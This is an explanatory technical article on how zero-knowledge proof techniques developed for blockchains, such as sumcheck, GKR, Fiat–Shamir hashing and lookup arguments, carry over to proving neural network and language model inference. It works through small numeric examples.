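# How far zero-knowledge tools built for blockchains carry over to proving neural network computation

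## What a zero-knowledge proof of a computation is, and what blockchains needed it for

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement can concern a computation, for instance that a program produced a certain output from a given input. The verifier checks the proof instead of rerunning the program. Theorists established in the 1980s and early 1990s that such proofs were possible, but they were long impractical. Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, estimates that a naive implementation would take trillions of years to prove even a very short computation. Practical systems arrived only in the past decade or so, and a16z crypto's *17 misconceptions about SNARKs (and why they hold us back)* gives much of the credit to people building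 blockchains.

Neural networks raise a similar problem. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a client who sends a prompt to a hosted language model cannot tell which model wrote the reply or whether the provider stored the weights at a lower precision than advertised. A proof could settle this without giving the client the weights. Such proofs are usually called zkML, short for zero-knowledge machine learning. Developers of zkML take many of their tools from blockchain projects, and how well those tools fit depends on how a proof works and on how a neural network differs from a batch of payments.

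### One proof from start to finish

In a simple example, a provider has a one-neuron network with two secret weights, 3 and −2. A client sends the inputs 5 and 4, and the provider answers 7. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) write the claim that the network produces this answer as f_θ(x) − ŷ = 0 in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*. The input x and the answer ŷ are public, while the weights θ stay with the prover.

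The prover runs the program and records every intermediate value, here the products 15 and −8 and their sum 7. This record, together with the weights, is the witness (or trace). It is much larger for a real model. Solberg, whose system Sable proves the output of open-weight language models, counts about 6 × 10¹¹ values for one text of 16,384 tokens run through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters.

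The computation is then written as equations that all hold only if each step was right: w₁·x₁ = a, w₂·x₂ = b, a + b = ŷ. Proof systems work with these equations in a finite field, usually the integers modulo a prime p, where every value has a fixed maximum size and division is exact. Sable uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1. Using a finite field creates a risk called wrap-around. Suppose p were 17 and the provider secretly used the weights 4 and 1. The true answer would be 4·5 + 1·4 = 24, but 24 leaves the remainder 7 when divided by 17, so the provider could still answer 7 and satisfy every equation. A designer has to prove that no value can grow large enough to wrap around.

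The prover now publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the witness. The commitment is often the root of a Merkle tree. To compute it, the prover hashes each piece of the data, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. Nobody can feasibly change an entry afterwards and keep the same root. Before hashing, many provers encode the data with an error-correcting code, so that witnesses differing in one entry become strings differing in a large share of their positions. A verifier who inspects a few random positions will then very probably notice a difference.

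Randomness also makes it possible to check a million equations at once. Subtract the right side of each equation from its left side and call the results e₁, …, eₙ. An honest prover's are all zero. Now treat them as the coefficients of a polynomial,

E(r) = e₁ + e₂r + e₃r² + … + eₙrⁿ⁻¹.

A polynomial of this degree that is not zero everywhere is zero at no more than n − 1 points. So if even one equation fails, a random r from a field with q elements gives E(r) = 0 with probability at most (n − 1)/q. For a million equations and Sable's prime, that bound is about one in 2,100, which is far too weak. Systems with small primes therefore draw r from a larger extension of the field. Sable draws most of its challenges from an extension with about 2¹²⁴ elements, and for an r drawn from a field that size, the bound is below one in 10³¹.

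The verifier cannot compute E(r) alone because it does not have the witness. Instead, the prover and verifier run the sumcheck protocol, which reduces a claim about a very long sum to a claim about the committed data at one random point. The prover then "opens" the commitment at that point by sending the value and evidence that it matches the commitment. These messages together form the proof. The verifier checks that each message is consistent with the one before, checks the openings against the root, and accepts or rejects.

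### Replacing the verifier's coin tosses with a hash

So far the verifier has supplied the random challenges, and only after seeing the commitment. The prover and verifier therefore have to be online at the same time, which doesn't work if thousands of computers must check the same proof at different times. In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed that the prover can instead compute each challenge as a hash of what it has sent so far. Anyone can later recompute the hashes.

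Thaler explains the details through versions that fail. A prover that picks its own challenges will pick ones that suit it. If the challenge for round i is the hash of the number i, the challenges look random, but the prover can compute them all in advance and choose its messages to fit. Hashing the messages prevents this, since any change to a message changes the challenge that follows. The hash must also cover the statement being proved. Several widely used systems left the statement out, which let a cheating prover build most of a proof first and then solve for an input that fit it. For a neural network, the statement would include the prompt, the output and the commitment to the weights.

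Removing the interaction makes a proof easier to attack, because a cheating prover can test forgeries without the verifier seeing the failures. A live verifier is unlikely to sit through a billion failed attempts, so Thaler considers a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of cheating per attempt tolerable in some interactive settings. If the same protocol is made non-interactive by hashing, an attacker can forge a proof with about 2⁶⁰ hash evaluations. In 2020, slightly fewer than 2⁶⁴ evaluations of SHA-1, an older hash function, cost $45,000 on graphics cards. The usual recommendation for non-interactive proofs is therefore 100 or 128 "bits" of security, meaning that forging one would take 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps of work.

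### Soundness, succinctness and zero knowledge

Soundness means that, whatever strategy a cheating prover follows, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most some small δ. The companion property, completeness, means that an honest prover succeeds. If soundness holds only against provers with realistic computing power, cryptographers call the system an "argument" rather than a proof. Practical systems that rely on hashes or other cryptography are arguments in this sense, though people usually call them proofs.

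A stronger form of soundness guarantees that the prover knows a witness. Proving only that a witness exists would show little about a neural network, because almost any answer has some set of weights that produces it. Requiring the weights to match a hash commitment does not fully solve this, because different weights can in principle have the same hash, although nobody can find them.

Succinctness means that the proof is short and usually also quick to check. Definitions of "short" differ. In the documentation of Halo2, a proof system from the cryptocurrency project Zcash, the proof's length must be polylogarithmic in the size of the circuit (the program written out as additions and multiplications), while a16z crypto accepts any length that grows more slowly than the witness. "Short" is also relative, since Solberg's proofs take 106 to 477 MiB. A succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge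 is called a SNARK, or a zkSNARK if it is also zero-knowledge.

Zero knowledge means that the proof leaks nothing about the witness. A proof can be sound and short and still leak information, as in the pipeline above, where the prover opens committed data at random points and every opened value is computed from the witness. One proof reveals little, but a provider would use the same weights repeatedly, and Solberg calculates that a system like Sable would expose closed weights after about 20,000 proofs. Sable is therefore a tool for models whose weights are already public.

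Thaler describes zero knowledge as an "add on", and designers often add it last. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) starts from a proof that reveals its witness, then replaces the prover's plain messages with commitments and blends the real witness with a random one. Adding zero knowledge can also bring restrictions. FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, hides the weights, but according to Solberg, a single weight commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches of requests.

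### What blockchains wanted

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement without trusting one another. On Ethereum, the largest blockchain that runs general programs, computers called validators traditionally each re-execute every transaction, so the network can go no faster than an ordinary validator. With proofs, one party can instead execute thousands of transactions while everyone else checks a short proof.

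Rollups, described in the Ethereum project's guide *Zero-knowledge rollups*, were the first systems to do this for Ethereum at scale. An operator collects a batch of signed transactions and runs them on its own machines. A Merkle tree holds all account balances, and a contract on Ethereum stores its root. For each payment, the operator must prove that the sender's account belongs to the tree and that subtracting the amount and rehashing gives the new root. It must then prove the same for the recipient, with the amount added. The contract checks one proof for the whole batch and replaces the old root with the final one.

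Most of this data is public. *Zero knowledge proofs for scaling blockchains*, by the rollup developer StarkWare, acknowledges that most "ZK rollups" do not use the proofs for their zero-knowledge property. a16z crypto suspects that the name stuck because Zcash, the first large deployment of SNARKs, did hide its users' data. This loose use of "ZK" matters for zkML, where a developer might use a fast "ZK" library that is not zero-knowledge and expose the weights it was meant to protect.

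In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation (2025) set out a plan to use proofs for Ethereum's own blocks. By that December, the time to prove a block had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds and the cost had fallen by a factor of 45, according to *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025). A trial in October 2026 took six to seven seconds, well inside Ethereum's 12-second interval between blocks (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*), though validators were still running the ordinary software. Security is now a bigger worry than speed. Kadianakis warns that anyone able to forge a proof could create tokens from nothing, on a network that secures hundreds of billions of dollars.

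### What a transformer computes

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each with a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks (64 in Qwen2.5-32B). Each block has two steps. The first, attention, multiplies the vectors by weight matrices to give every token a query, a key and a value, then scores each token's query against its own key and the keys of earlier tokens. The softmax function, exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), turns the scores s₁, …, sₖ into positive weights that add up to one, and the block uses these weights to average the values. The second step multiplies the vectors by further matrices with a simple non-linear function in between. Before each step, a normalisation rescales the vectors to keep them in range. After the last block, one more matrix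 product gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the highest-scoring token, or draws one at random according to the scores, and repeats the procedure with that token appended.

Matrix products consist of additions and multiplications, which proof systems handle directly. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves transformers one layer at a time, identifies softmax, the non-linear functions and normalisation as the parts that are hard to translate directly into a circuit.

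### The two workloads side by side

| | A block of transactions | A transformer's forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Main operations | Hashes, signature checks, balance updates | Billions of multiply-adds, plus softmax, normalisation and activation functions |
| Numbers | Integers of 32 to 256 bits | Floating-point numbers, often of 16 bits or fewer |
| Control flow | Many branches that depend on the data | Nearly the same steps for every input of a given length |
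| Memory | Registers and unpredictable reads and writes | Large arrays, read in an order known in advance |
| Secret data | Often none | Often the weights, which can run to billions of numbers |
| Correct result | Exact, the same on every machine | Can shift slightly with the hardware code and batch size |

Some of these differences make neural network computations easier to prove. A prover for general programs must account for every instruction fetch and register access, while a prover for a fixed graph of array operations does not. Benno and colleagues exploit this by proving relations between whole arrays at once. Peng and colleagues note that networks are organised in layers, which suits proof methods that work through a circuit layer by layer.

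Neural networks are harder to prove than blockchain programs because of their scale and number format. Thaler observes that blockchains created demand for proofs of relatively simple statements, for which even provers that needed a lot of computation were good enough. A language model's computation is too large to count as simple in this sense, and its floating-point arithmetic has no single right answer until someone specifies every rounding step. The programs that blockchain validators run don't have this rounding problem because the whole network must agree on every bit.

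### What counts as carrying over

A blockchain tool can carry over to neural networks in three ways. Builders can use it unchanged, as *NanoZK* does with Halo2, its proof system. They can keep its core and change the parts that do not fit, as Benno and colleagues did with Jolt, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), which is a system that proves the correct execution of any program compiled to a processor's instruction set. They kept Jolt's lookups, which prove that values appear in a fixed table, but applied them to array operations instead of processor instructions, and they replaced the commitment scheme. Builders can also borrow only an idea. Jolt has a fast method for checking registers and memory, and Benno and colleagues say they learned from it that consistency takes much less work to prove when the pattern of reads is predictable. Builders who use a tool unchanged also get its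 tested code and security analysis, which they do not get by borrowing only an idea.

Some of the tools used for both blockchains and proofs of neural network computation were not built for blockchains. Several of the most important parts are older than Bitcoin, the first blockchain, which started running in January 2009.

- **1985:** Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduce interactive proofs.
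- **1986:** Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau introduce arguments. Fiat and Shamir publish their hashing method.
- **1992:** The sumcheck protocol appears in a journal paper by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan.
- **2008:** Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum publish the GKR protocol, which applies sumcheck to a circuit layer by layer, from output back to input. Paul Valiant describes the forerunner of recursion, in which one proof shows that a verifier accepted another.
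- **2013:** Thaler gives fast sumcheck provers for matrix products, two years before Ethereum's launch.
- **2018:** Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues publish FRI, a test at the heart of many hash-based commitments, and the STARK proofs built on it. A system called Arya introduces lookup arguments, according to a16z crypto.
- **2020:** Plookup appears, the lookup argument from which Solberg dates the whole technique.
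- **2021:** zkCNN applies sumcheck to image-recognition networks.
- **2022:** Ulrich Haböck publishes LogUp, the lookup method that Sable uses.
- **2024:** Jolt builds a virtual machine around lookups and sumcheck.

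## Matrix multiplication and the sumcheck protocol

Matrix products account for most of a transformer's arithmetic. Proof systems handle them directly, but writing them out in full requires many constraints. Each entry of an n×n product C = AB is a sum of n terms, and C has n² entries, so a general circuit contains about n³ multiplications and needs a constraint for each one. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, one feed-forward layer multiplies a 32×768 matrix, which represents 32 tokens, by a 768×3,072 weight matrix. This takes 75 million multiplications, although the two matrices and their product have only 2.5 million entries in total.

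### Freivalds' check

Checking a matrix product takes less work than computing it. In a method Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1979, the verifier checks the claim that C = AB, for n × n matrices, by picking a random vector v and comparing Cv with A(Bv). This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 3n² multiplications, and according to Georgetown University's *Lecture 5*, the prover has no extra work.

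As an example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and do all arithmetic modulo 101. The product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With v = (1, 2), Bv is (17, 23) and A(Bv) is (63, 143), which reduces to (63, 42). Cv is also (63, 42), so the check passes. If the prover claims 51 instead of 50 in the last entry, Cv becomes (63, 44) and the check fails. In a field with q elements, a wrong C passes the check for a random v with probability at most 1/q. The prover must fix C before it learns v. Otherwise it could construct a wrong C that passes for that v.

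Freivalds' verifier, however, needs all three matrices. In a neural network, one of them may hold secret weights, and another is often an intermediate result for the next layer. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) gives the example of finding the diameter of a graph with a million nodes, which involves repeatedly squaring a matrix. The answer is one number, but sending even one of the matrices would take terabytes. Thaler's protocol needs only kilobytes of communication because it replaces the matrices with polynomials.

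### Turning matrices into polynomials

The multilinear extension of a matrix is a polynomial that reproduces the matrix's entries and has degree at most one in each variable. For a 2×2 matrix with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, it is

A(x, y) = (1−x)(1−y)·A₀₀ + (1−x)y·A₀₁ + x(1−y)·A₁₀ + xy·A₁₁.

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives one entry of the 2×2 matrix. Any other pair of field elements gives a weighted mix of all four entries. For larger matrices, each bit of the binary row and column numbers gets its own variable, so a 1,024×1,024 matrix has an extension in 20 variables. If a dimension is not a power of two, the prover pads the matrix with zeros.

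Each matrix has exactly one multilinear extension, so a wrong C has a different extension from the right one. By the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, two different polynomials of total degree d agree on at most a fraction d/q of all points. The extension of an n×n matrix has total degree at most 2 log₂ n. A verifier who compares the two extensions at one random point (r, s) therefore misses a wrong C with probability at most 2 log₂ n / q.

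The verifier still needs the correct value to compare with, and this comes from the identity

C(r, s) = Σₖ A(r, k)·B(k, s),

where k runs over the ordinary index values. If r and s are a row number and a column number, this is just the definition of a matrix product. Both sides have degree at most one in every variable of r and s, and only one such polynomial passes through the entries of C, so the two sides agree everywhere. A claim about n² entries has become a claim about a single sum of n terms.

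### The sumcheck rounds

Suppose the verifier draws r = 2 and s = 3 for the matrices above. The left side is 2·19 − 3·22 − 4·43 + 6·50 = 100. On the right side, setting the row variable of A to 2 gives A(2, X) = 5 + X, and setting the column variable of B to 3 gives B(X, 3) = 8 + 2X. Their product g(X) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) equals 40 at X = 0 and 60 at X = 1, which add up to 100.

In the sumcheck protocol, the prover sends a polynomial g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 100. A dishonest prover could send a different polynomial with the same total, so the verifier also draws a random challenge, say 7, and computes g(7) = 264, which is 62 modulo 101. It then evaluates the matrices' extensions, A(2, 7) = 12 and B(7, 3) = 22. Their product is also 62 modulo 101, so the verifier accepts.

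The right-hand column below shows a prover that claims the last entry of C is 51 instead of 50 and adds 3 to the true polynomial to hide the error.

| Step (modulo 101) | Correct C | Wrong C |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed value of C(2, 3) | 100 | 5 |
| Prover's polynomial at 0 and at 1 | 40 and 60 | 43 and 63 |
| Their sum | 100, matches the claim | 5, matches the claim |
| Prover's polynomial at 7 | 62 | 65 |
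| A(2, 7)·B(7, 3) | 62, accept | 62, reject |

Whatever incorrect quadratic the prover sends, at most 2 of the 101 possible challenges let it escape detection, because two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. The prover can also escape earlier, when the verifier draws r and s. Raising the last entry of C by 1 changes C(r, s) by r·s, which is zero if r = 0 or s = 0. Together the two chances come to at most 4 in 101.

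For larger matrices, k has log₂ n bits, and the protocol takes one round for each. In the first round, the prover adds up the terms over all settings of the other bits and sends the result as a polynomial in the first bit. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed sum, then draws a random challenge t₁. The polynomial's value at t₁ becomes the new claim, about a sum half as long. After the last round, the claim is about a single product, A(r, t)·B(t, s), at a random point t. Each round gives a cheating prover at most a 2/q chance of escaping detection, and the total error is at most 4 log₂ n / q. In the field Thaler used, which has 2⁶¹ − 1 elements, that is less than 2 in 10¹⁷ for n = 1,024.

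### What the prover and verifier pay

The verifier can evaluate the extensions itself in about n² steps by reading each matrix once. If the prover has committed to a matrix, the prover can instead open the commitment at the required point. The verifier never sees that matrix, so the method also works with secret weights.

Thaler's main contribution for matrix products was a fast prover. Before the first round, the prover combines the rows of A into a single row A(r, ·) and the columns of B into a single column B(·, s), which takes O(n²) steps. The remaining sum is over two lists of n numbers. The prover folds both lists to half their length after each challenge, so all the rounds together take O(n) steps. Including the multiplication itself, the prover takes T(n) + O(n²) steps, where T(n) is the time of any algorithm for computing the product. Proving the ordinary multiplication circuit gate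 by gate would take O(n³) steps and O(n³) memory.

Thaler multiplied two 1,024×1,024 matrices in 2.17 seconds with ordinary integers and in 9.11 seconds with field arithmetic. Producing the proof added 0.03 seconds. The verifier took 0.67 seconds in this experiment. Figures from Georgetown University give 0.09 seconds for the verifier and 264 bytes for the protocol's messages. Proving would probably compare less favourably with ordinary multiplication today, because the baseline was a simple program on an ordinary processor, and graphics cards have since sped up low-precision matrix products far more than field arithmetic.

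### Chaining layers with GKR

Sumcheck can be repeated across layers because it reduces a claim about a matrix product to claims about the matrices being multiplied. Suppose a network has two linear layers, H = XU and Y = HW, with weights U and W. The verifier starts with a claim about Y at a random point. One sumcheck reduces it to claims about H and W, and a second reduces the claim about H to claims about X and U. The verifier checks the claim about X itself, since the prompt X is public, and the prover opens its commitments to U and W to prove the claims about them. The prover never sends or commits to H.

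The GKR protocol does the same for any circuit of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. Let Vᵢ(z) be the extension of the gate values in layer i, counting from the output. Two further polynomials describe the wiring: addᵢ(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z adds the values of gates b and c in the next layer and 0 otherwise, and mulᵢ does the same for multiplication. The layer equation, which ZKDL Camp derives in its course notes, is

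Vᵢ(z) = Σ_{b,c} [ addᵢ(z, b, c)·(Vᵢ₊₁(b) + Vᵢ₊₁(c)) + mulᵢ(z, b, c)·Vᵢ₊₁(b)·Vᵢ₊₁(c) ].

Sumcheck reduces a claim about Vᵢ to claims about Vᵢ₊₁ at two points. The verifier combines these into one claim using random weights, then repeats the process at each layer until it reaches the input.

For a circuit with S gates, a direct implementation of the prover takes on the order of S³ steps. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Thaler reduced this to S log S, and Thaler then removed the logarithm for circuits with regular wiring. His prover was less than 10 times slower than a C++ program that only evaluated the circuit. According to Solberg, the later system Libra reached linear time for general circuits. Regular wiring also helps the verifier, which must evaluate the wiring polynomials. If those polynomials have no simple structure, the verifier needs a slow preparatory phase. Neural networks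 have regular wiring because they apply the same operation across whole arrays.

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021), a system for image recognition, was the first well-known network prover of this kind. Image networks of that time relied on convolutions, which slide a small filter across an image. A convolution is equivalent to multiplying two polynomials, and the usual fast method applies a Fourier transform to both, multiplies the results entry by entry and transforms back. A Fourier transform is multiplication by a fixed, highly structured matrix, so a variant of the matrix protocol applies. Proving a transform of N values takes the zkCNN prover time proportional to N, while computing the transform takes on the order of N log N. zkCNN also lets gates read directly from the input layer. In the original GKR protocol, a gate reads only from the layer directly before it, so weights have to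 be copied from the input through every layer until they are used.

### Linear layers and attention in language models

*zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses the matrix identity for every linear layer of a language model. Proving the product of an m×n matrix and an n×p matrix takes on the order of mn + np steps, compared with mnp for the multiplication itself. Attention also multiplies queries by keys and softmax output by values, and neither product involves weights directly. zkLLM proves both by sumcheck and handles the softmax between them with a lookup argument called tlookup.

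Sun and colleagues isolated the attention proof in one layer of models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the resources it required depended much more on text length than on model size. The score matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens, and the softmax step has to process every entry.

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Thaler's protocol but reduces the constant factor in the prover's O(n²) work. In linear layers, the prover spends most of its time computing the combined row A(r, ·). The standard method uses up to about four field multiplications per matrix entry, and in zkGPT's large field a multiplication takes several times as long as an addition. zkGPT first splits the rows into groups so that the prover needs fewer distinct row weights. For 1,024 rows, 32 weights within each group and 32 across groups are enough. It then skips the zeros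 added as padding, which make up 44% of the entries when a 768×3,072 matrix is padded to 1,024×4,096. Finally, because every entry is an integer of about 16 bits, the prover can build a table of multiples of each weight by repeated addition and read the products from it.

For that matrix, about 4.5 million additions replace 8.4 million multiplications and 4.2 million additions. On one processor thread, proving time fell from 0.25 to 0.037 seconds for the GPT-2 feed-forward product, and from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds for all of GPT-2's weight matrices. The last two savings depend on padding and on small integers, so they apply to quantised neural networks but not to matrix products in general.

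zkGPT also proves many layers at once. In a non-interactive GKR proof, each layer's challenges depend on the messages for the layer before, so processor cores can share work only within a layer and spend much of their time waiting for one another. Qu and colleagues have the prover commit to the rounded output of every layer. The checks for different layers no longer depend on one another, and the prover can place them side by side in a wide, shallow circuit. On 32 threads this cut the time for the layer-by-layer sumchecks from 20.3 to 5.7 seconds.

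This arrangement includes matrix products as a stack, with the relation C(i, j, p) = Σ_c A(i, j, c)·B(i, c, p), where i numbers the products. The published equation for proving this relation replaces i by a random value on both sides and sums only over c, which is not correct in general. For example, with the two 1×1 products 1·1 and 0·0, the left side extends to 1 − i and the right side to (1 − i)². The sum has to run over i as well, with a weight that selects each product in turn. This adds only log₂ M rounds for M products.

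### One pass for a whole transcript

A language model writes one token at a time, so a straightforward system would produce a separate proof for each token. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead covers every token with one proof of a single run of the model over the finished text. This run gives the same scores at each position as generating the text step by step, because the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The system is meant for agents, which alternate between writing text and calling tools, and additional proofs tie each tool's output to the transcript.

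A linear layer takes less work to prove when all the tokens are handled in one matrix product, as the formula for the prover's work implies. Suppose 512 token vectors are each multiplied by a 768×3,072 weight matrix. Proving these products separately means going through the weights 512 times, or about 1.2 billion entries. Stacking the vectors into one matrix and proving a single product reduces this to about 2.8 million entries, counting both the vectors and the weights.

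Rounding could make the two ways of running the model give different results. If the scale factors that turn real numbers into integers were fitted to the text, a later token could change how an earlier value was rounded. Wang and colleagues avoid this by deriving the scales from the weights alone. They report that zkAgent's prover is 767 times faster than zkGPT's on a 512-token GPT-2 transcript. Much of this speedup comes from replacing one proof per token with a single proof, so zkAgent does not necessarily prove an individual forward pass hundreds of times faster.

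### Where the method came from

Complexity theorists developed sumcheck to find out what interactive proofs can do in principle. Lecture notes from MIT introduce it as a way to prove a kind of statement that has no known succinct classical proof. One early use was to count the solutions of a logical formula with n variables, which takes the prover at least 2ⁿ steps. GKR reduced the prover's running time to polynomial. Thaler's motivation in 2013 was cloud computing, where a business wants to check work it has handed to a provider.

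For matrix products, neural network provers drew on academic work that blockchain provers took up later. *Understanding GKR*, an explainer from the blockchain development company ChainSafe, describes GKR as largely ignored in favour of simpler designs based on polynomials in one variable, until projects such as Jolt and Expander renewed interest in it. zkCNN predates both projects.

Blockchain projects contributed mainly engineering. Sun and colleagues built their graphics-card prover on ec-gpu, a software package from the Filecoin blockchain, and on BLS12-381, an elliptic curve that Zcash's developers designed. Blockchain provers also moved to small prime fields. Sumcheck's challenges are then drawn from an extension field, where each multiplication takes several ordinary ones. In *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic*, Thaler gives a prover that keeps most multiplications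 in the small field, though it performs more of them in total. Solberg uses a simpler version in Sable, running the first and longest round of every sumcheck on small-field values.

Some companies now build directly on blockchain provers. Shahabi's *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* describes JSTprove, a toolkit that the company Inference Labs built on Expander, the prover of the blockchain company Polyhedra. Shahabi argues that GKR suits neural networks because the prover commits only to inputs and outputs. This is true of the commitments for a circuit with only additions and multiplications, but a real network also has to round its numbers.

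### Where the remaining cost goes

Sumcheck is efficient only for polynomials of low degree. Every function over a finite field can be written as a polynomial, but for rounding, taking a maximum or computing an exponential, the degree is usually close to the size of the field. The chain of claims therefore breaks wherever a network rounds or applies a non-linear function. At each break, the prover commits to the new values, uses a lookup argument to show that they are correct, and starts a new chain.

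In the GPT-2 feed-forward layer, sumcheck reduces 75 million multiplications to a few passes over 2.5 million entries. Each of the layer's 98,304 outputs must still be rescaled and passed through an activation function. zkGPT's complete proof of GPT-2 took 21.8 seconds: 12.1 for lookups, 5.7 for the layer-by-layer sumchecks, 3.2 for combining claims about the input and 0.8 for committing to intermediate values. Without a step that merges neighbouring rounding operations, lookups alone would have taken 22.4 seconds.

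The amount of data the prover commits to also grows with the non-linear steps. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the score matrix of one attention head in zkLLM has 4.2 million entries, and the prover commits to nine arrays of that size: the scores, five arrays of the digits it splits them into, two arrays of partial results and the softmax output. The prover commits to the weights only once, but opening that commitment takes time proportional to the number of weights, even in a proof about a single token.

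The same pattern holds for larger models. Running 16,384 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications in the linear layers alone. Sable's prover commits to about a thousandth as many values, but it has to encode and hash each one, and it also needs 7 × 10¹¹ lookups. At this sequence length, attention makes up about half of the prover's work, according to Solberg.

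## Lookup arguments for activation functions, softmax and range checks

A finite field has no natural ordering. Modulo 101, the numbers −3 and 98 are the same element, so additions and multiplications give no direct way to tell whether a value is negative, which is what ReLU, the activation function max(0, x), depends on. Traditionally, the prover works around this by writing x in binary. Each bit b needs an equation b² = b, which only 0 and 1 satisfy, and a further equation checks that the bits, weighted by powers of two, sum to x. Proving that one number lies below 2³² takes 32 of these bit equations, and a network would need a similar proof for every neuron.

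Rounding has the same problem. Division in a finite field is exact, so 23/8 modulo 101 is 66 (because 8·66 = 5·101 + 23), while the correct rounded value is 3. The prover can instead use a range check, a proof that a value lies in a given interval, to show that 23 + 4 − 8·3 = 3 lies between 0 and 7. Adding 4 makes the result round to the nearest integer instead of down. A second range check, on the result itself, rules out wrap-around. Without it, the false result 16 would pass, because 23 + 4 − 8·16 = −101, which is 0 modulo 101. Sable rounds this way, using one committed value and two lookups per output.

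GELU (a smoothed version of ReLU), softmax and normalisation are harder still, because they involve exponentials, divisions and square roots. Designers can approximate these functions with polynomials, but this adds error, and the results still need rounding.

With a lookup argument, the designer computes the function once for every allowed input and publishes a table of input-output pairs. The prover then shows that every pair in the witness appears in the table. For a range check, the table lists the numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1. A lookup takes the same amount of work for GELU as for ReLU. According to ZKDL Camp, lookups speed up ReLU by a factor of up to 20 in Bionetta, a system for proving small networks on users' own devices.

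### Plookup

According to *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives* (Haböck, 2023), Arya, the earliest lookup argument, handled repeated values inefficiently. Gabizon and Williamson published a much more efficient method in *plookup* (2020). Gabizon worked at Aztec, a company that builds private transactions for Ethereum.

In Plookup, the prover merges the lookups and the table into one sorted list. Suppose the table is 0, 1, 2, 3 and the prover looks up 2 twice. The merged list is 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, and its neighbouring pairs are (0,1), (1,2), (2,2), (2,2) and (2,3). These are the table's own neighbouring pairs plus one pair of equal values for each lookup. If the prover had looked up 5, the merged list would contain the pair (3,5), which is neither. The verifier compares the merged list's pairs with the expected pairs by comparing a product over each collection, evaluated at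 random challenges.

Blockchain developers wanted lookups mainly for hash functions and processor instructions. Both use bitwise operations such as XOR, which are as awkward to express in a finite field as ReLU. o1Labs, the developer of the Mina blockchain, uses a 256-row table for the XOR of two 4-bit values. Wider inputs must be split into pieces; in Aztec's *plookup.test.cpp*, a test file in the company's proof library, the XOR of two 32-bit numbers takes six lookups on pieces of at most 6 bits. Polygon uses Plookup throughout its zkEVM, a prover for Ethereum programs, to connect a main component to specialised ones.

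### LogUp on a five-row ReLU table

Haböck developed LogUp, first published in 2022, at the blockchain companies Orbis Labs and Polygon Zero. Virtual machines there had to range-check many columns of values against the same table, about 70 of them in Polygon's System Zero. LogUp replaces Plookup's sorted list with a count of how often the prover uses each table row. If w₁, …, w_N are the looked-up values, t₁, …, t_M the table entries and m₁, …, m_M the counts, then every wᵢ is in the table exactly when some choice of counts makes

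Σᵢ 1/(X − wᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(X − tⱼ)

hold as an identity in X, provided that N is smaller than p. The name comes from calculus: the left side is the derivative of the logarithm of the product of all (X − wᵢ).

A small example is ReLU on the inputs −2 to 2, with arithmetic modulo 101. Each table row is a pair (x, y), so the verifier draws a random β, here 10, to combine the pair into one number, x + βy. The prover looks up ReLU(2) = 2, ReLU(−1) = 0 and ReLU(2) = 2 again.

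| x | ReLU(x) | Combined entry t | Count m |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 22 | 2 |

The verifier draws X = 24. Modulo 101, 1/(24 − 22) = 1/2 = 51 and 1/(24 + 1) = 1/25 = 97. The left side is 51 + 97 + 51 = 199, which reduces to 98. The right side is 1·97 + 2·51, which also reduces to 98, so the verifier accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that ReLU(−1) = 1. The combined value is −1 + 10·1 = 9, which is not in the table. Since 1/(24 − 9) = 27, the left side becomes 51 + 27 + 51 = 28. With the old counts, the right side is still 98, so the verifier rejects. If the prover moves the count for x = −1 to the row for x = 1, whose output is 1, the right side becomes 71 and the verifier still rejects.

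Other counts would not help the prover, except by luck. As X approaches 9, a term on the left side grows without bound and no term on the right matches it, so the two sides cannot be the same function. Multiplying out the denominators turns their difference into a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 5, so at most 5 of the 95 usable challenges can fool the verifier. Sable draws X from a far larger field, and Solberg bounds the chance of error for a group of about a billion lookups at roughly 2⁻⁹³ per attempt.

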